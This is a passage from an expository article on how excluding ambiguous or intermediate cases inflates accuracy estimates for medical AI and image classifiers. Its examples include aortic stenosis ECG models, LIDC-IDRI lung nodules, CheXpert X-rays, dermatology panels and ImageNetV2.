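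UpToDate is a reference program, not a record of harm to patients, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient would mean that at least half of the 101 patients had none, yet it counts 84 patients with a serious one.

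## Intermediate disease left out: heart valves and lung nodules

A patient can be hard to classify even when the scan is easy to read, because the disease is close to the threshold for a diagnosis. Case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately, tend to leave such patients out. Pavlou and colleagues write that the patients in these studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and that the controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity.

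This can happen even when nobody intends it. According to a textbook chapter, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, case-control studies do not start with people whose condition is unknown, so their participants tend to have more clear-cut diagnoses than patients in a clinic. AI developers still often use this design for a first test because it is convenient and makes a reference standard easy to establish. Pavlou and colleagues warn that it can leave out patients who have several conditions or another illness that mimics the disease.

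### What a threefold overestimate means

Pavlou and colleagues cite two attempts to measure the inflation. In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 accuracy studies and found that case-control designs overstated a test's performance threefold compared with studies that recruited from a clinical population. A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses found that studies overstated performance by 50% when they did not enrol patients consecutively.

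Neither figure refers to accuracy, which could not triple from any starting point above 33%. Both refer to the *diagnostic odds ratio*, a single number that combines sensitivity and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

The odds ratio is the odds that the test flags a diseased patient multiplied by the odds that it clears a healthy one. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, each of these odds is 4 and the odds ratio is 16. Tripling it to 48 raises both measures to 87.4% if the increase is split equally between them. If the whole increase comes from sensitivity, sensitivity reaches 92.3% and specificity stays at 80%. For a test that starts at 90% on both, tripling the odds ratio with an equal split adds only 4 points to each. Raising the odds ratio by 50%, again split equally, takes the 80% test to 83% on both measures.

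Pavlou and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, which found a diagnostic odds ratio 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without. If sensitivity and specificity both started at 80%, a fourteenfold rise in the odds ratio would bring both to about 94%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the analysis of 31 meta-analyses, the odds ratio was nearly five times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies used that design, and the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Selection can also make a study understate accuracy. If clear-cut patients skip the study because the reference test is invasive or expensive, the remaining patients are harder to diagnose than average. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence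 that case-control designs affect accuracy estimates. Across the biases it covered, the effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

All of this evidence comes from comparing separate studies, which may differ in other ways too. An experiment that removes the intermediate patients from a single pool measures the effect more directly.

### An experiment with heart valves

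In *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment with patients of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They trained AI models to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The inputs were electrocardiograms, ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and the reference standard was an ultrasound scan of the heart.

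Ultrasound measures the narrowing on a continuous scale. One criterion for severe stenosis was a valve opening below 1 cm², while an opening between 1 and 1.5 cm² pointed to moderate stenosis. A patient whose measurements are just outside the severe range therefore has a definite answer, "not severe", but may have a heart much like that of someone just inside it.

Tseng and colleagues set aside 102,926 of their 258,607 patients for testing. Of these, 2,608 had severe stenosis, 1,225 moderate, 8,330 mild and 90,763 none. The first model had to distinguish patients with severe stenosis from all the others. For the second model, the researchers removed everyone with mild or moderate stenosis from both training and testing. They also removed everyone with a leaking aortic or mitral valve or a narrowed mitral valve.

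| Model trained on | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | Full range | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Extremes only | Extremes only | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Extremes only | Full range | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |

Leaving out intermediate disease inflated the second model's AUC by 0.05, its sensitivity by 1 point and its specificity by 11 points (the difference between the last two rows). It also roughly doubled the model's odds ratio, from about 13 on the full range to about 28 on the extremes.

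For a doctor, the main consequence is more false alarms. Severe stenosis affected only 2.5% of the test patients. About one flagged patient in eight would have it based on the figures from the extremes, compared with about one in fourteen based on those from the full range.

Almost all of the loss was in specificity because the removed patients all counted as "not severe". If a model is meant to detect both moderate and severe stenosis, patients with moderate stenosis count as diseased, and leaving them out inflates sensitivity instead. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* describes an earlier model meant to detect both. The model's sensitivity was 75%, and it missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. Testing it on severe cases alone would have given a sensitivity of 83%.

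However, intermediate stenosis cannot explain the whole drop in specificity. Patients with mild or moderate stenosis made up only 9.5% of those without severe disease. If the second model had flagged all of them and kept its 84% specificity on everyone else, its overall specificity would have been 76%, but it was 73%. The patients with other valve problems must account for some of the drop.

The AUC depended on the training data as well as the test patients. When Tseng and colleagues ran the first model on the extremes, its AUC was 0.88, hardly better than on the full range. If the extremes were easier for any model, the first model should have gained more. The second model may have learned to separate diseased valves of any kind from healthy ones, which is enough when the test contains nothing in between. Training set size does not seem to be the reason, because retraining the first model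 on a random sample as small as the second cohort left its AUC at 0.87.

Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest, and they think doctors could still use a model built on the extremes if those doctors expect it to do worse than its published scores. Their full range was itself slightly incomplete, because they excluded patients whose ultrasound measurements disagreed with the doctor's written conclusion, and such disagreements are most likely near a boundary.

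### Lung nodules rated 3 out of 5

Every patient in the Mayo Clinic study had an ultrasound result, so the researchers could put the intermediate patients back and score them. Researchers can't do this for most cases in LIDC-IDRI (the Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative), the best-known public collection of lung scans. It holds 1,018 CT scans from seven medical centres, and researchers use it to test software that judges lung nodules, small spots that may be harmless or cancerous.

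Up to four radiologists marked each nodule of at least 3 mm and rated it from 1 (highly unlikely to be cancer) to 5 (highly suspicious), assuming the patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. Most of the nodules have no biopsy result, so researchers build an answer key by averaging each nodule's ratings. They label the nodule benign if the average is below 3 and malignant if it is above 3, and they usually delete the nodule if the average is exactly 3.

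Qin, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels*, counted 2,505 nodules. By this rule, 1,044 were benign, 512 malignant and 949 uncertain, so leaving out the uncertain ones removes 38% of the total. Qin and colleagues list other studies that extracted between 891 and 2,669 nodules from the same collection, depending on the software, the database version and how the ratings were combined. Two papers that report accuracy "on LIDC-IDRI" may therefore have tested quite different nodules.

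An average of 3 usually doesn't mean that the radiologists took opposite sides. Qin and colleagues found that two radiologists' ratings differed by an average of 0.77 points for uncertain nodules, 0.78 for benign ones and 1.05 for malignant ones. The rule therefore mostly removes nodules that radiologists individually could not classify as benign or malignant, and keeps some on which they disagreed.

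Qin and colleagues could reasonably delete these nodules because they wanted to know whether suspicious nodules have more airways and blood vessels around them than harmless-looking ones, and comparing two clear groups can answer that. The same reasoning does not justify deleting them from a test of diagnostic software, because doctors will run the software on nodules they cannot classify.

Removing the uncertain nodules also leaves a task that can mostly be solved by size alone. Of the 1,556 nodules that Qin and colleagues kept, 92% of the benign ones were no more than 10 mm across, and 72% of the malignant ones were larger. A rule that calls every nodule above 10 mm malignant and the rest benign would match the labels for 85.7% of them, compared with 67% for calling every nodule benign. The uncertain nodules averaged 7.5 mm, much closer to the benign average of 7.0 mm than to the malignant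 average of 14.5 mm. The same rule would call 85% of them benign, but nobody knows how often it would be right.

### What 91.5% on clear nodules leaves open

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Radiomics*, built a system meant to reflect the ambiguity in radiologists' judgements. They trained it on all 2,635 nodules in their version of LIDC-IDRI, including the uncertain ones. They tested it on a "low ambiguous" subset of 1,183 nodules that at least three radiologists had rated, with an average rating other than 3, on scans with slices no thicker than 3 mm. The system was right on 91.52% of the subset. Training on the uncertain nodules helped slightly, since a version trained only on the subset scored 90.87%.

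The system's 91.5% accuracy on the clear nodules excludes the other 1,452, which make up 55% of the total. Its accuracy on the full collection could be anywhere from 41%, if it got all of those wrong, to 96%, if it got them all right. Deciding them by coin toss would give 69%.

Not all of the unscored nodules were hard, since some were left out only because of thick slices or too few ratings. For a nodule with an average rating of 3, the ratings don't give a right answer, so the range describes what a biopsy of every nodule might show. Yang and colleagues explain that they tested only the clear subset because labels for the rest are "not trivially defined".

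During scoring, Yang and colleagues also left out 73 nodules that the system did not classify because it had outlined them as extremely small. If all 73 were in the test subset, counting them as errors would lower the 91.5% to about 86%.

### The exclusion in 2026

Researchers still exclude nodules with middle ratings. Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh (2026), in *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification*, removed every nodule with an average rating between 2.5 and 3.5, a wider band than usual, "to reduce label noise". They also required ratings from all four radiologists, which left 809 nodules. Most of their models had an AUC above 0.90, and the best reached 0.96.

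Tripodi and colleagues wanted models that give trustworthy probabilities and flag uncertain cases, so that doctors can send those cases to an expert. The exclusion conflicts with this aim because it removed the nodules that radiologists themselves were unsure about, which would be the obvious test of that ability.

In *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, Narayanan (2026) also drops nodules rated 3, but warns that this "should not be interpreted as improving clinical reliability", because indeterminate cases still matter in real clinics. Even without these cases, Narayanan's two small models had AUCs of 0.552 and 0.558, barely better than guessing.

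One reason may be that Narayanan treated each radiologist's rating as a separate test item instead of averaging them. Suppose three radiologists rate the same nodule 2, 3 and 4. Dropping the 3 removes the uncertain rating but keeps the disagreement, because the two remaining items show the same nodule with opposite answers. A system that gives the nodule a single answer must get one of them wrong.

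### Putting the uncertain nodules back

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis*, measured what happens when the middle group stays in. They started with 686 solid nodules from LIDC-IDRI, having already discarded those on which radiologists disagreed most. Almost half of the 686, 338 nodules, were in the group with an average score of 3. They then trained and tested the same kind of image classifier under different rules for that group:

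| Nodules with an average of 3 | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.905 | 82.2% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| Counted as benign | 0.875 | 86.9% | 58.5% | 95.4% |
| Counted as malignant | 0.810 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 52.9% |

Dropping the uncertain nodules gives the highest AUC, by 0.03 over one alternative and by almost 0.10 over the other. Accuracy goes up when the uncertain nodules count as benign, but this is misleading because 77% of all the nodules are then benign, and the classifier misses 42% of the malignant ones. The researchers retrained the classifier each time, so these differences are not pure overestimates. No one knows which of the two labels is closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues note that the uncertain nodules look more like benign ones, but they distrust that conclusion while it rests on radiologists' opinions.

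### Nodules with a confirmed diagnosis

To test against laboratory diagnoses instead of opinions, Zhang and colleagues collected 330 nodules that surgeons at Shanghai Chest Hospital had removed, half benign and half malignant. The classifier trained on LIDC-IDRI without the uncertain nodules was right on 60.3% of the surgical ones, compared with 82.2% on LIDC-IDRI. It correctly identified 89% of the malignant nodules but only 32% of the benign ones. A classifier trained with the uncertain nodules labeled benign did somewhat better, at 66.4%, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

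The hospital, the patients and the reference standard all changed at once, so the 22-point drop does not measure the overestimate from deleting rating 3. Surgeons also seldom remove nodules that look harmless, so the benign ones in Shanghai had presumably looked suspicious, and a clinic would see many easier ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the surgical nodules themselves, it still reached only 61.5%, so training on radiologists' opinions does not fully explain the poor result. The researchers suspect that CT images may not show enough to settle some of these diagnoses.

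Radiologists' own scores also vary widely from one set of nodules to another. In *A radiomics-based decision support tool improves lung cancer diagnosis*, three radiologists had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on 252 large nodules. In *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025), twelve radiologists had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.94 on scans from a large American screening trial. These scores matter when interpreting *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans*, which reports an AUC of about 0.99 on LIDC-IDRI nodules classified by radiologists, because a system that reproduces radiologists' opinions almost perfectly also reproduces their mistakes.

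AI systems can score highly against confirmed diagnoses. The system that Bodard and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.98 on the screening-trial patients and 0.945 on a separate group of 273. In the European part of that second group, where every patient had chronic obstructive lung disease, the AUC was 0.874. Most of the researchers work for Median Technologies, which develops such software. They criticize LIDC-IDRI for basing its labels on opinion and including few early cancers.

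Bodard and colleagues also object to LUNA16, a nodule-detection competition that uses part of the same collection. Its official scoring does not penalize a system for marking many of the suspicious findings outside the answer key, which they say inflates results. A competing detector they tested did markedly worse on the screening trial than on LUNA16.

Another public collection, from the LUNGx Challenge, includes some nodules with confirmed diagnoses. *Deep Learning Applications in Computed Tomography Images for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, a review, describes a system with an AUC of 0.991 on LIDC-IDRI and 0.941 on LUNGx. But its developers had retrained it on LUNGx before testing it there, so the second figure does not show how well the original system would have performed on new nodules. Without retraining, the drop might have been larger, but it would still have combined the effect of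 the deleted ratings with the effects of different scans and a different reference standard. Zhang and colleagues did not use LUNGx because it is small and had no uniform method for establishing which nodules were benign.

A clean comparison would require testing one system on clear and uncertain nodules from the same scans, with a confirmed diagnosis for each nodule. LIDC-IDRI comes closest to allowing this, because it includes diagnostic records for 157 patients. Qin and colleagues found a definite diagnosis for 113 of them, who had 339 nodules in total. However, the diagnoses apply to patients, and a patient with lung cancer can also have harmless nodules. For most of the 258 nodules in patients with cancer, the records don't show whether the nodule itself was malignant.

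## Chest X-rays and skin photographs on which doctors disagree

Test builders can keep disputed cases and report a separate score for each level of agreement, instead of deleting them as many researchers do with lung nodules rated 3. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with chest X-rays in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*.

Elangovan and colleagues used the 500 test X-rays of CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for a list of findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each finding, the majority label (yes or no) served as the reference standard. The researchers compared four general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with three other radiologists who had read the same X-rays. The comparison covered nine findings.

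### An expert as a biased coin

What score should a competent radiologist get on such a test? Suppose that a share *p* of experts gives the majority label on an X-ray. Elangovan and colleagues treat a further expert with the same training as a coin that lands on the majority label with probability *p*, which gives

expected accuracy = *p*

If 60% of experts call a heart enlarged, another expert has a 60% chance of agreeing with them. When the level of agreement varies across the X-rays in a test, the expert's expected accuracy is the average of these percentages over all the X-rays.

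Actual scores vary around this figure by chance, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for *N* X-rays. On 100 X-rays with *p* = 0.6, the standard error is about 5 points, and the expert has roughly one chance in 60,000 of getting 80 or more right. With *p* = 0.9, that chance is 99%. Someone who flips a fair coin can expect to score 50% in both cases, so the expert's expected lead is 40 points when nine experts in ten agree, but only 10 points when six in ten do.

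F1 also depends on how common the finding is. If a share *m* of the X-rays is positive, the expert expects to find *mNp* positives. Misses and false alarms together come to *N*(1 − *p*), because the expert departs from the majority label equally often on positive and negative X-rays. F1 is twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus all the errors:

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 if 50% of the X-rays are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. A good doctor can therefore have a low F1 on a rare disease.

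In the model, *p* is the share of all experts who would agree, and five votes give only a rough estimate of it. If four in five experts would give the same answer, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time. Some X-rays in the unanimous group are therefore less clear-cut than the votes suggest, so Elangovan and colleagues set *p* to 0.97 for that group instead of 1. They also warn against treating an adjudicator's ruling as certain, because when a third doctor settles a disagreement between two others, a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way.

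Software can score higher than *p*. If 60% of all radiologists favour an answer, a program that always gave that answer would match the majority of a five-person panel 68% of the time. An individual radiologist would match it only 54% of the time, because the radiologist and the panel each sometimes choose the less popular answer. The formula's 60% assumes a panel large enough that its majority always favours the popular answer. A model that outscores doctors on disputed cases may simply be more consistent than they are.

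### Scores at each agreement level

The three radiologists' average accuracy across the nine findings was 95% where the panel was unanimous and 63% where it split three to two, close to the coin-toss model's predictions of 97% and 60%. The model was less accurate for some findings. Where four of the five panel members agreed about support devices, such as pacemakers and breathing tubes, it predicted 80% and the radiologists scored 90%, perhaps because a lone dissenting vote is often a slip that few other radiologists would repeat.

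The accuracies for three of the findings were:

| Finding | Panel members agreeing | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| | All X-rays | 500 | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| Lung opacity | 3 of 5 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| | 4 of 5 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
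| | 5 of 5 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| | All X-rays | 500 | 86% | 81% | 80% |
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| | All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

A test that included only X-rays on which the radiologists all agreed would overstate Gemini 3's accuracy by 16 points for an enlarged heart and by 8 points for lung opacity. Across all nine findings, the overestimate averages about 8 points for Gemini 3 and 10 for the radiologists. Support devices are an exception. Both models score 72% on them with or without the disputed X-rays, so their mistakes on that question have little to do with what radiologists find hard.

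These overestimates assume the majority label is correct. When the panel splits three to two, a radiologist who agrees with the minority may be right, and there is no biopsy or later scan to settle the question. The 63% measures agreement with a panel, so the share of patients whom the radiologists diagnosed correctly could be higher or lower.

The unanimous X-rays inflate the scores, but they also show most clearly how far the models trail the radiologists. Across the nine findings, Gemini 3 was about 10 points less accurate than the radiologists on unanimous X-rays and 3 points less accurate on those with a three-to-two split. The split X-rays also distort comparisons between models. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat Gemini 3 on these, while Gemini 3 was clearly better on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues point to earlier claims of expert-level AI on CheXpert, where one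 model had an F1 of 0.60 and radiologists had 0.62. They argue that disputed cases can produce such a near-tie even when the model is much weaker.

They also looked at about 200,000 mammograms from a breast screening programme. Two doctors had read each one, and a further reading had settled any disagreement. A commercial AI system was 42 points less accurate than a typical doctor where the two readers agreed, and 25 points less accurate where they disagreed. This evidence is weaker than the X-ray evidence because no independent doctor had read the mammograms. The "typical doctor" was an answer picked at random from the existing ones, which guarantees a perfect score wherever those answers agree.

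### What F1 hides

Elangovan and colleagues rely heavily on F1, and some of their most striking comparisons look different when measured by accuracy. For support devices, the radiologists are more accurate than the models on split X-rays, with 67% against 62% for Gemini 3 and 60% for GPT-5.1. But the radiologists' F1 falls from 0.98 on unanimous X-rays to 0.72 on split ones, below the models' F1, which stays near 0.76 on both.

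F1 ignores correctly cleared negatives, so a program that answered "yes" every time would score 0.73 on the 50 split X-rays, 29 of which had a majority of "yes" votes. Gemini 3 came close to doing that. Its published scores imply that it found at least 28 of the 29 devices and raised a false alarm on at least 18 of the other 21 X-rays. On the unanimous X-rays, it reported a device in roughly half of the 187 patients who all five radiologists agreed had none. These false alarms are hard to excuse as a difference of opinion, and it would be difficult to show this fault with the split X-rays alone.

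F1 exaggerates the gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists in detecting an enlarged heart. Gemini 3's F1 is 0.02 lower than theirs on all the X-rays and 0.35 lower on the unanimous ones, which Elangovan and colleagues cite as a case where the overall score hides a weak model. But only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Gemini 3's scores are consistent with four found, two missed and 13 false alarms, and with so few positives, a small number of false alarms can lower F1 sharply. The gap in accuracy was 7 points on the unanimous X-rays and 6 points on all of them.

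Keeping only agreed cases also removes most of the positives. By the majority label, 151 of the 500 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The filter would keep about a third of all the X-rays but only six of those positives, or 4%. For partly collapsed lungs, it would keep 32 of 153 positives. Radiologists agree far more readily that a chest looks normal than that it shows a particular disease. Nobody could estimate sensitivity from the remaining X-rays, although specificity would look excellent.

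Elangovan and colleagues would keep the disputed cases. They want researchers to report results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts themselves do not score highly, and to give the number of cases and share of positives at each level. For yes-or-no questions, they distrust any conclusion about a model's quality that rests only on an overall score below 80%.

### A distribution in place of one label

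Skin conditions are harder to score because there are hundreds of possible answers. In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) used photographs from ordinary cameras and a list of 419 conditions. Each dermatologist wrote a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that might explain the picture, with ties allowed.

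The usual way to turn several lists into one label is to give a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second choice 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Tied conditions share the weight of their rank. The condition with the largest total becomes the label.

Six dermatologists looked at one of the photographs. Out of a total weight of 8.67, their lists give 2.83 (33%) to hemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, and 2.33 (27%) to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The label is hemangioma, which leaves out melanoma even though melanoma appears on five of the six lists and hemangioma on only four. A program that names melanoma as its only guess gets no credit.

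Stutz and colleagues treat the 33% and 27% as estimates, since a different six dermatologists would have produced somewhat different figures. They draw 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities that vary around the panel's own. For each set, they take the most probable condition as the label and check whether the program's guesses include it. The *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is the average result over all the sets.

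The label for the photograph above switches between hemangioma and melanoma from draw to draw. Suppose program A guesses atypical nevus (an unusual mole), hemangioma and ordinary mole, while program B guesses hemangioma, ordinary mole and melanoma. Under the usual method, both get full marks because both lists contain hemangioma. Under the adjusted method, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.99.

How much the draws vary depends on a *reliability* setting, which works roughly like the number of dermatologists behind the estimate. At infinite reliability, every draw is the same and the method gives the usual score. Nobody knows the right setting, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of them. They also tried a different statistical model, Plackett–Luce, which treats each ranked list as a series of picks without replacement, with more probable conditions more likely to be picked first.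 Under that model, program A scores 0.70 on the same photograph instead of 0.52.

This score depends on the researchers' assumptions, so a sceptic could prefer the simpler one it replaces. Stutz and colleagues reply that the usual score also rests on an assumption, complete trust in the panel, which researchers seldom state.

Over the whole test set, they found that the usual method can overstate accuracy by several percentage points. The top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. For one of the four classifiers, the share of cases in which its top three predictions included the label varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. In a stricter test, where a classifier's top two or three conditions had to match the panel's, scores fell dramatically and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

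Every photograph stays in the test, so this inflation comes from dropping opinions. If the label changes from draw to draw, no single guess can be right every time, so even an ideal program scores below 100%. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the program makes more mistakes than anyone thought.

More careful labelling would not remove most of the uncertainty. Stutz and colleagues discussed the most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures and little of it to annotators' mistakes. By that account, most of these photographs are ambiguous items rather than faulty ones. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk helped somewhat, but many cases still had votes in more than one group, so it is unclear which cases to count in a figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases".

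Using a single label per case can also undermine a safety guarantee. In a method called conformal prediction, a program lists possible diagnoses and adjusts the list's length so that it contains the right one a stated share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports that lists of skin conditions tuned on majority labels to reach 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own answers. Tuning on labels drawn at random from the experts' combined opinions closed the gap.

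### Partial credit

Soft metrics use the whole spread of annotators' answers. The simplest one gives an answer credit equal to the share of annotators who chose it. If three of five radiologists answer "yes" for an X-ray and two answer "no", then "yes" earns 0.6 and "no" earns 0.4, so a program that agrees with the minority still gets partial credit. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) makes the related point that clinicians' uncertainty affects evaluation results.

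Partial credit is fairer to defensible answers, but it makes experts harder to tell from guessers. When experts split three to two on a case, a radiologist who gives the majority answer 60% of the time and the minority answer 40% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 on average, and a coin-flipper scores 0.50. Scored against the majority label, they would average 0.60 and 0.50. Elangovan and colleagues argue more generally that when experts are close to evenly split, no scoring method can reliably separate an expert from someone guessing. Partial credit therefore gives a fairer picture of performance on disputed cases, but it doesn't make those cases any more useful for ranking systems.

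### Skin photographs by panel agreement

In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), Rikhye, Loh and colleagues kept disputed cases in their test and reported scores by level of agreement. The 2,500 cases came from a Stanford system that other clinicians use to consult dermatologists online. Clinic staff took most of the photographs, and patients took the rest. Three dermatologists reviewed each case and ranked possible diagnoses, and the diagnosis with the most combined weight across their lists became the label. The AI got credit if any of its top three guesses matched the label. The comparison column shows the scores of the Stanford dermatologists who originally assessed the cases.

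| Photographs | Panel's first choices | AI | Stanford dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken in a clinic | All three agree | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| | Two agree | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| | None agree | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| Taken by patients | All three agree | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| | Two agree | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| | None agree | 61.6% | 72.9% |

The results for the clinic photographs follow the same pattern as those for the chest X-rays. The AI is 10 points behind the dermatologists when the panel is unanimous, level with them when two members agree, and slightly ahead when none agree. In that last group, the label is a condition that at most one panel member ranked first, so failing to match it is weak evidence about the skill of the AI or the dermatologists.

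The AI scored 73.6% on all clinic photographs, so testing it only on unanimous cases would have raised its score by 8 points. On patients' own photographs, it scored 70.7% overall, and testing it only on unanimous cases would have added just 1.5 points. On these photographs, the AI did no better when the doctors were unanimous than when two agreed, which suggests that something other than ambiguity caused many of its errors.

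The published group sizes are inconsistent. Rikhye and colleagues put 40.7% of the clinic photograph data in the group with no agreement, but the 284 patients they list for that group are only 22% of the patients in the three groups. For patients' own photographs, the corresponding figures are 35.3% and 15%. A separate table gives a third set of counts. The percentages fit the confidence intervals better, because an interval as narrow as the one around the AI's 63.0% (59.1 to 66.8%) requires about 600 cases, not 284. Weighting the three clinic scores by the percentages gives an overestimate of nearly 10 points, and weighting them by the patient counts gives 6 or 7.

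The mix of conditions affected the AI's score about as much as ambiguity did. The AI's training data included many cases of acne, eczema and psoriasis, while skin infections were more common at Stanford. When Rikhye and colleagues drew 500 clinic cases to match the training mix, the AI's score rose from 73.6% to 83.6%. The dermatologists' score fell only slightly, from 78.7% to 77.3%, so the AI went from 5 points behind them to 6 points ahead.

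The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a larger comparison by Anriot and colleagues, with 652 physicians and 1,117 standardized cases. Under conditions meant to resemble routine practice, the AI model beat less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists.

Rikhye and colleagues excluded few cases for being hard to diagnose. They left out 12 that the panel could not diagnose and 19 that showed several conditions at once. Other researchers filter much more heavily. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) begins with 716 cases from SCIN, a public collection of photographs that people took of their own skin. It keeps only the 318 whose images all three dermatologists independently considered gradable, which removes 56% of the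 cases before any model is tested.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examines close-up skin images that doctors and software both get wrong, and attributes the errors to ambiguity in the images. Rikhye and colleagues note that dermatologists faced with an ambiguous case examine the patient further, ask targeted questions or take a biopsy. Their test data did not record which patients needed a biopsy or a visit, so they could score the AI on the condition it named but not on whether it recognised that a photograph was not enough.

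## ImageNet photographs chosen by how clearly they show their label

Expert opinions are expensive, so few medical studies can sort thousands of cases by how far doctors agree. Online workers can judge everyday photographs cheaply. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used such judgments to build three versions of one test, which differed in how clearly the photographs had to show their label, and ran the same models on all three.

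The test they copied comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. In the standard version, a model sorts 50,000 photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "mongoose" or "great white shark". The ImageNet team searched image sites for each category's name, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed the object. A picture entered the collection only if enough workers picked it, so the original test already excluded the least clear photographs.

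### Three tests from one pool

Recht and colleagues followed the same procedure, gathering 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the original test. Each worker saw a category's definition and a grid of 48 photographs, and ticked every photograph that contained the object, even if partly hidden. At least ten workers judged each photograph. A photograph's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who ticked it.

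Selection frequency is the share of workers who tick a photograph, which can differ from the level of agreement among them. If three workers in ten tick a photograph, its selection frequency is 30%, but the other 70% agree that the object is absent.

The grids also contained photographs from the original test, which gave those a selection frequency too. The researchers then drew ten photographs per category under each of three rules:

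- MatchedFrequency copies the mix of selection frequencies found among the original photographs of that category.
- Threshold0.7 takes photographs that at least 70% of workers ticked.
- TopImages takes the ten photographs with the highest selection frequency.

The table gives the accuracy of three of the 67 models tested. AlexNet is an early neural network, ResNet-50 is widely used, and PNASNet had the highest accuracy on the original test.

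| Test | Average selection frequency | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | PNASNet | Average change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 56.5% | 76.1% | 82.9% | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 73% | 44.0% | 63.3% | 72.2% | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 85% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 80.2% | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 93% | 58.2% | 78.1% | 83.9% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy is about 14 points higher on average on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small models of similar accuracy. PNASNet gets 27.8% of the photographs wrong on MatchedFrequency and 16.1% on TopImages. When the models get five guesses per photograph instead of one, the average difference falls to 10 points.

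None of these figures shows how much accuracy is overestimated for photographs as people take them. Both the workers and the researchers had to accept a photograph before it entered any of the three sets, and there are no scores for the rejected photographs.

The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why, in which each model has a skill *s* and the photographs in a test have difficulties spread around an average *μ* with standard deviation *σ*:

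accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(1 + *σ*²))

Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a given position. Choosing clearer photographs lowers *μ*, which raises every model's accuracy without changing their ranking. The table fits this fairly well, since going from MatchedFrequency to TopImages raises the quantity inside the brackets by 0.36 for AlexNet, 0.44 for ResNet-50 and 0.40 for PNASNet.

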